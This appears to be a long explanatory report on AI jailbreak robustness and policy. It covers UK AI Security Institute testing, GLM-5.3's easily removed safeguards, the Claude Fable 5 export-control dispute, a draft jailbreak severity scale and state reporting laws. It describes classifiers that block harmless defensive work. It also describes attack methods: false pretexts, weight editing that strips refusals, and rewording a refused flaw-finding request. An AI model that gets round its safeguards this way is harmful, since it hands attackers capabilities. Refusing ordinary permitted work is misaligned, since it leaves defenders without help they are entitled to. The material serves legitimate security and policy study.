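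Effort is harder to measure than a failure rate. Davies uses the time his team needs, which he calls "a pretty rough metric". That time depends on the testers' skill, the attacks they already know, and luck. If a tester had the same small chance of success in every minute, two searches on an unchanged model would differ in length by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. Expert testers search more methodically than that, so their times probably vary less, but each search still gives only one observation.

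### What the institute found

Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks, which he compares to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information rather than a single toxic remark. The team had found one in every system it had tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

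The times varied enormously. The first comparison below comes from the institute's report and the other two from Davies's talk.

| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful content and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
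| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first comparison shows that companies made progress. The institute did not name the two systems, so it is unclear whether one company made both. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as "between model generations", which could mean successive models from the same developer. The tester used an already public attack on the earlier system but had to invent one for the later system. This difference is probably better evidence of progress than the 40-fold ratio, which compares only one time for each system.

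Seven hours is still only about one working day for one expert. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, which is reassuring if the attacker is a lone poisoner, but much less so if it is a government with a staff of specialists. Seven hours is also only the time the first attacker needs. If that person publishes the attack, others can copy it, as the tester did in 10 minutes on the earlier system. The time to first success is therefore a poor measure of how well a model is protected a week later, which depends on how fast the developer notices and responds.

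The second comparison shows that the progress was narrow. A company may build a monitoring model that looks only for biological misuse, leaving refusal training as the only safeguard for other subjects. Biology is also easier to guard than many subjects because some dangerous biological requests have few innocent uses, so the company can block them without annoying many legitimate users. Coverage was patchy even within a subject, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Davies points out that a model can look very robust in the developer's documentation while people post its toxic answers online soon after release.

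More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks, although some researchers had expected greater capability to make models harder to trick. The institute used data from a public competition, run with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), a small effect beside the 40-fold difference between the two systems. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a disguised request that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

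The institute attributes the improvement mainly to the effort and money that companies spend on safeguards. The weak correlation is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because it leaves 90% of the variation unexplained. However, Davies's team found several companies' models harder to break after the companies added safeguards. If the explanation is right, models will remain easy to jailbreak on a given subject until the company funds safeguards for it.

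All these times are for models released by October 2025. The *AI Security Leaderboard* found in 2026 that safeguards on the leading companies' flagship models had since become stronger, so the same testers might now need longer. Davies also expects attackers to keep improving. He said his own team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress.

The team reports what it finds to the developer and helps to fix it, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for a set of Anthropic classifiers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Even the public report does not name the systems whose times it gives, so neither an attacker looking for the weakest system nor a school trying to avoid it can use the report to identify it.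 Such secrecy is customary in security, but the institute already favoured it when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

The testers pose as attackers with malicious requests, so these figures don't cover a distressed user who rephrases a question about self-harm. The institute also runs randomised trials to test whether people become emotionally dependent on AI, but those trials track changes in users and don't measure how long it takes to break a safeguard.

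### GLM-5.3 and the limits of a fix

When testers break a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can change it for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't change the copies people already have. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were about as quick to break as the worst-defended closed models. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any monitoring.

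The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company described protections including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while security partners tested the model. It then released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them.

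A month later, Anthropic researchers reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They tried three kinds of technique and ran each variant 50 times (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*).

| What the technique relied on | How often GLM-5.3 complied | The same technique against Claude |
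|---|---|---|
| A false pretext | 64% | Claude refused |
| Control over how the model runs | 92% | Anthropic's service does not allow it |
| Changes to the weights | 100% | Outsiders do not have the weights |

These results are failure rates, like those from a safety test, but they measure failures under attack, as a security test does. The 64% comes from 50 runs, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Fasano and colleagues accurately write that the attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but according to Vonk, the pretext was the only attack that could be tried on them. Most of the contrast is due to who holds the weights, and a comparison of refusal training alone could use only the pretext.

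Anthropic's researchers spent about $4,400 on computing to change the weights of Z.ai's model, and estimated that a practised team would need about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Changing the weights is not a jailbreak in the usual sense, because it involves no prompt. It also doesn't breach an access control, because Z.ai gave the weights away under a licence that permits changes.

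How dangerous the altered model is depends on what it can do, and measurements of that also depend on how testers count successes. Anthropic's researchers asked it to build complete attacks on a known flaw in the Chrome browser, and it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at such attacks, succeeded in 56. On the same benchmark, CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the best American model at 100%, and it put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models overall. Vonk explains that CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success. Counting the best of three alone makes a large difference, because a model that succeeds in 12% of single attempts would succeed at least once in three about 32% of the time if the attempts were independent.

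Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it gains commercially if people conclude that open models are unsafe. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a calmer view. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports his observation that by October 6, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but victims often cannot tell which tools an attacker used. Anthropic's commercial interest does not undermine the most important measurement here, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release.

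Z.ai can repair its own service and train the next version differently, but it cannot recall copies of the model. A company that offers GLM-5.3 to its own customers can put a classifier around it and so take responsibility for those customers. Websites that distribute altered versions can delete them, but not from the computers of people who already have them. Vonk describes whoever removed the refusals as "answerable to no one". Better refusal training would not solve this. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, the previous version, CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

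One safeguard that could still work after the model's release is to leave certain harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that this can work, but considers it unclear how precise or effective it would be in practice. This seems especially difficult to do for cyberattacks, because a model that can find and fix flaws in software has learned much of what an attacker needs.

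The people who maintain the software under attack did not build the model and have no say over it, but they can fix the browser. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview to help with such fixes, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Open models can help with the same work, and Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer developers should have such tools too.

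The maintainers are short of time. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks and one from November 2025 on longer tasks. Defenders therefore had four to seven months after an ability appeared in a closed model before anyone could download a model that matched it. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

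## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak becomes a national security matter

On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic, which had released the model three days earlier, took it offline for everyone that evening. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first by the US government to explicitly limit the release of a leading AI model.

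The jailbreak got Fable 5 to find flaws in software, which is routine work for defenders and also an early step in many attacks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous that was, and they had no common scale for measuring it. Anthropic published a draft scale after the model returned.

### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together. They are the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about cyberattacks.

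An AI researcher soon claimed in a public post to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing to answer after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers run separately, so getting past a refusal does not switch them off. Anthropic added that a true jailbreak must also give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition is much narrower than NIST's, which counts talking a model out of a refusal as a jailbreak even if the answer is harmless.

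The second report came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and had far greater consequences.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
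| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The export control order reaches Anthropic |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly, but accounts differ on how the government found out. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy raised it almost by accident, on a call about something else, and that White House officials referred him to Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials to share its report and at least five other companies called them too. Either way, Anthropic had far less time for a fix than coordinated disclosure normally allows.

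The order required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreign national in the United States access to a controlled technology as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

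Export controls are an odd remedy for a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 open to Americans without changing any safeguard, and an American criminal could still have exploited the flaw. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI services.

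### The government's position

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X on June 13. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* adds that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

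Sacks called this "a reasonable safety request" and said Anthropic's reaction was at odds with its image as a safety-minded company (quoted in Reece, 2026). He described the repair as a matter of safety, but the government used a national security power to enforce it.

Another official, speaking anonymously, told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also accuse Anthropic of failing to honour a recent executive order on AI, and of releasing Fable 5 knowing that someone might jailbreak it.

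Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company had earlier said only that Anthropic gave notice several times and officials did not object.

The government's best argument starts from the fact that Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. Officials who learned of a gap in Fable 5's safeguards on Thursday night could not know by Friday how much of that ability an attacker could use. A pause of a few days would have given them time to find out, with only modest disruption.

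Mistrust probably also contributed. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency had been urging emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, which suggests the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order.

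Sacks denied that an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of its models had played a part. Senator Mark Warner was sceptical. He told CyberScoop that the administration had often weakened export controls while being openly hostile to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic set out its objections on the night of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. But Anthropic had already reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order.

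Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer, and that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

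After the order ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

The dispute over whether Amodei refused a fix is partly about time. Anthropic finished its repair about two weeks later, so in 90 minutes, or even a whole day, it could realistically only have withdrawn the model. Officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw it while the company investigated, and Anthropic does not seem to have offered to.

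Anthropic's tests support its claim about the flaws described in the report, but they don't show whether the same wording, if it had worked on more difficult code, could have drawn out a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. That question mattered to the government. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the published comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers found.

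### An outside reading of Amazon's report

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They asked the models to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked for the code to be fixed and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

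Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. She argues that defenders have to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes every day, so the model was doing what they need. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though she says they had not read the report.

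She is right that the requests were ordinary. But Fable 5 refused a request to look for flaws, then revealed some when the researchers reworded the task. Its safeguards were set to block the first request, so the second fits the usual definition of a jailbreak, even if the result was harmless. Anthropic eventually called it a minor jailbreak.

Moussouris and Anthropic also describe the riskiest output differently. She refers to scripts that test patches, while Anthropic refers to code that demonstrates an exploit. These could be much the same thing, because the simplest way to test a patch is to see whether the attack still works.

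Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution about her criticism. But she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so she had something to lose by criticising the order.

Amazon's researchers meant no harm and caused none. Officials worried that someone might use the technique later. The intent test cannot classify an attack that has not happened. A later attacker would gain something only if Fable 5 could do things that other tools could not.

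### The safety margin

Many cybersecurity tasks are dual-use, meaning they help both attackers and defenders. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the tasks its cyber classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
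| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; fixing simple or already known flaws | Allow, with occasional mistakes |

The high-risk category includes security assessments of safety instrumented systems. The classifier would therefore block an engineer's request for Fable 5's help in testing controllers like those in the Triton attack, because the classifier has no information about whether the engineer is authorized to make the request.

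Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these its safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and harmful requests should score 60 or more. If it blocked only requests scoring at least 60, a harmful request that it scored slightly too low would get through. Blocking from 40 leaves room for error, but it also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 60.

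The margin also limits many jailbreaks. Suppose a disguise lowers the rating of any request by 15 points. A fairly innocent request falls from 50 to 35 and gets through, but a request for a working attack falls from 90 to 75 and is still blocked. Real disguises are less predictable, and a very good one might lower the attack request to 20, which would get it through. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model.

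Anthropic describes three kinds of jailbreak in these terms:

- A minor jailbreak unblocks something inside the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous request just beyond it.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific kind of harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 minor, including Amazon's, and says nobody had found a universal one. On June 12 it had called the Amazon technique "narrow", which could suggest something worse than minor in its later scheme.

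The line between high-risk and low-risk tasks is harder to enforce than the list suggests. A request to review a file looks the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only the best experts would notice. Neither the user nor a classifier that checks the request can know which it contains until the model has reviewed the file. A classifier that checks the answer has more information, but it would still have to judge whether another model could have found the same flaw.

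### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier for the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block others.

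When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. Some users may therefore still get the answer that the classifier stops Fable 5 from giving. That makes sense if the aim is to keep people away from Mythos-level abilities, but it also suggests that the blocked answers were never very dangerous.

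The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not published how many. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. Blocking the technique proved more feasible than she expected, but she was right that it would weaken the model for defenders. In July, she complained again about "trigger-happy guardrails" that slow defenders down while their adversaries keep working.

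Anthropic can later narrow the margin to block fewer harmless requests. It has already done so for biology, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a revised classifier that blocks many fewer harmless questions.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their opinion of the original safeguards fits poorly with the department's own order, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

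Willison noted reports that the heads of Anthropic's safeguards team and its red team, which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, were meeting the Commerce Department in Washington. These talks led to the repair. He also quoted a source who thought the solution might come down to an "attitude fix", which would mean the two sides had to settle more than the flaw itself.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

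Anthropic blamed some of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Developers could not tell which reports to handle first, and governments had no standard for when to act. Anthropic began work on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early draft after Fable 5 returned.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

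| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same, or only an expert could tell the good answers from the bad | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack or target it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
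| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential | It is already public or very easy to find |

The assessor adds the scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

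If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. An attacker gains nothing from the technique, however broad, easy or well known it is.

The assessor can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They can raise it if the jailbreak produces a single very dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique seldom works. They can also raise it if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed one.

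Anthropic did not publish a level for Amazon's jailbreak, but its account implies CJS-0. If much weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero and the other axes would not have counted. At least one of those axes might have scored high, because Amazon's researchers found the technique within two days of the release and it consisted mainly of asking the model to fix code. An official who believed that the technique gave access to Mythos's abilities would have scored capability gain much higher and reached a very different level. The scale would not have ended that disagreement, but it would have shown both sides that they disagreed about capability gain.

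Adding the scores can also give the same total to two jailbreaks that may need different responses. A jailbreak that offers a small gain but is broad, easy and public might call for a quick new filter. One that offers experts a large gain but is narrow, difficult and secret might call for a warning to the makers of the software at risk.

The scale applies only to cyberattacks, and its first axis would work badly elsewhere. A suicidal teenager can find most information about methods with a search engine, so by this measure a chatbot that supplied it would add no capability. In a case like Adam Raine's, the danger comes from the conversation's effect on the user.

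### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free logging component that a huge number of programs use. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The jailbreak would have been serious, because it would have given the attacker a way into servers all over the world. A jailbreak that produces the same output today provides no capability gain and is rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

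A CVSS base score describes only the flaw itself, so it does not change in this way. Log4Shell has the maximum score of 10 and will keep it no matter how many scanners can detect the flaw. CVSS covers changing circumstances, such as whether attack code is circulating, through separate ratings that many users leave out.

Each approach suits its purpose. An administrator with an unpatched server needs to know that Log4Shell is still as damaging as it was in 2021, while a developer deciding whether to wake its staff over a jailbreak needs to know what the jailbreak lets people do that they couldn't do before. A jailbreak that only reveals a flaw everyone can already find adds nothing.

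The moving baseline has a drawback, though. As models improve, abilities that once seemed alarming become normal and stop counting toward a jailbreak's severity. A developer's jailbreaks may even be rated less severe because a competitor has weak safeguards. If anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove its refusals, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to do what GLM-5.3 already does could score zero. The public would then face more danger than before, even though no single company had made the situation worse.

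Choosing a baseline was a familiar problem before Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI companies, wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that how to choose one "remains an open question".

A test of whether other models can find the same flaws would also miss differences in speed. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that people would find most vulnerabilities eventually and that AI simply finds them faster. If two models can both find a flaw, but one needs an expert's help for a week and the other searches 1,000 programs overnight, the second helps an attacker much more. The draft accounts for speed by giving its highest score to jailbreaks that greatly accelerate experts.

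### Reporting a cyber jailbreak

Anthropic runs an unpaid programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The programme excludes techniques that only make Claude reveal its system prompt, because Anthropic publishes those prompts.

The severity of a report determines how fast Anthropic responds. The company said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start on preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

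Anthropic also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing, and give officials earlier access to powerful new models. The government could therefore become involved soon after a jailbreak is reported if it is rated highly, whether Anthropic's staff consider it a safety or a security matter, but the company might handle a low-rated one alone.

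Publishing a jailbreak technique raises its discoverability score, which is reasonable because publication helps attackers. Keeping the technique confidential helps keep the score low, but a developer cannot know whether an attacker has already found it and said nothing, so a low score may be little more than a guess.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. The idea had previously appeared in one company's draft. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy.

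These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. Ferreira's headline does not mention discoverability. If the Forum left discoverability out, publishing a jailbreak would no longer raise its rating, but the rating would also give less warning that a technique had begun to spread.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had already signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the weaknesses that may compromise a model's "safety, security, or intended functionality", so a company can report a jailbreak without deciding which of the three it has damaged.

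### Should developers grade themselves?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their objection to self-grading partly on experience. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. The two report that even FAR.AI's experience has been uneven. Companies listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act.

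Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low grade for Amazon's jailbreak. Its most powerful models were offline, and it had just raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and was preparing to go public.

The draft scale partly addresses the objection. Anthropic published the scale's criteria, so outsiders can now argue that a particular score is wrong. The rule against lowering a level also prevents a company from discounting an embarrassing result after calculating it.

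But the rule protects a level only after someone has scored the axes. A company that wants a low grade can give the capability gain a zero, which ends the scoring. Whether other tools can do the same thing is a technical judgement, and outsiders can check it only if they have the jailbreak and its output. In Amazon's case, Moussouris apparently had to rely on Anthropic for the report. The draft also does not specify who decides whether to raise a level.

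Outside evidence on Fable 5's safeguards has so far mostly supported Anthropic. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to see how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, whereas breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The result is more persuasive because the head of FAR.AI is a critic of self-grading. However, FAR.AI published it four weeks after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, so it is weaker evidence about the safeguards that Amazon's researchers got past. It also measures how hard a model is to jailbreak, whereas the dispute in June was about how much a successful jailbreak mattered.

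Moving the grading to the Frontier Model Forum would only partly solve the problem. In testimony the Forum published, its executive director listed six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They compete, so each has some reason to object if a rival's jailbreak is graded too leniently. Amazon even reported a jailbreak in an Anthropic model after investing at least $13 billion in the company. But all six benefit if governments hear of fewer severe jailbreaks. The list also doesn't include SpaceXAI or Z.ai.

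A government could do the grading instead, but the events of June are not encouraging, because the administration never published its evidence and was in a dispute with the company it was judging. It has since set up a more regular process. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to release the framework publicly. Outsiders can therefore examine Anthropic's draft criteria for a dangerous jailbreak more easily than the government's criteria for a dangerous model.

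The security industry partly addresses this problem by allowing more than one CVSS severity score for the same flaw. The vendor usually scores its own flaw, but others can score it too. The US National Vulnerability Database did so with EchoLeak, and Microsoft's own score was the higher of the two. A second score for a jailbreak would need an assessor with access to the technique, the model and a fair sample of competing tools. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already have much of that access, and either could score a jailbreak without publishing the prompt.

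## One jailbreak under the reporting laws of California, New York and the European Union

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. That promise is voluntary, as are the programmes through which companies accept outsiders' reports. Laws in California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents, and a New York law will do the same from January 1, 2027. Under these laws, a developer's duty to report a jailbreak depends mostly on what people do with it.

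### An invented jailbreak

Suppose a company has trained one of the most capable models in the world. It runs the model on its own servers and offers it through a website and a phone app in California, New York and the EU. It earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU's code of practice for advanced models. Three things then happen:

- A researcher finds a universal jailbreak and emails it to the company. Nobody comes to harm.
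- A criminal uses the jailbreak to write ransomware, which locks a small firm's computers and costs it €200,000.
- A gang uses the jailbreak to attack a hospital network. Four patients die because their treatment comes too late.

In both attacks the model writes the code and people decide what to do with it. Suppose also that the company learns its model was used in the attacks, though in practice it might not.

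### California: harm on a very large scale

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

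- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- people lose control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

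A defeated safeguard is not on the list of events that a developer must report. Even stolen weights count only if somebody is injured or dies. Deception by the model is the only event that a developer must report before any harm occurs. In a jailbreak, the user deceives the model, so the developer has nothing to report unless a disaster follows.

The company therefore has no duty to report the researcher's discovery or the attack on the small firm. It probably has no duty to report the hospital attack either. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious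 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The hospital attack killed four people, and a gang directed it.

If the jailbreak had instead produced expert-level instructions for a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, the company would have to report it. A chemical attack that killed four would be harder to classify. The company could argue that four deaths were too few for a catastrophic risk to have materialised. The state could reply that the weapon might foreseeably have killed more than 50, and that the four deaths resulted from that risk. The law also excludes risks from information publicly accessible in a similar form elsewhere, which is a legal version of the uplift test.

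When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must meet a shorter deadline and tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A dangerous jailbreak that nobody has used does not trigger this deadline, because it is not yet a critical safety incident.

California lawmakers amended SB 53 so that some kinds of critical safety incident count only if they actually result in harm. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists this among the changes made to answer opponents, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

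SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish. A company that kept advertising its weapons safeguards as unbroken after the researcher's email could break the law even if it never had a reportable incident.

### New York: the same definition and a shorter deadline

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four kinds of incident, so the company would not have to report any of the three events. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, 2026).

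A developer must report a qualifying incident to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won these terms from Governor Hochul, who had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a requirement to report only confirmed incidents.

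The difference matters when evidence builds up slowly. Suppose that after a chemical attack with 60 deaths, the company finds conversations in its logs on a Monday that match the attack, but takes two weeks to confirm the connection. Under New York's law, the report could be due that Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed the connection, which would give it 15 days from then.

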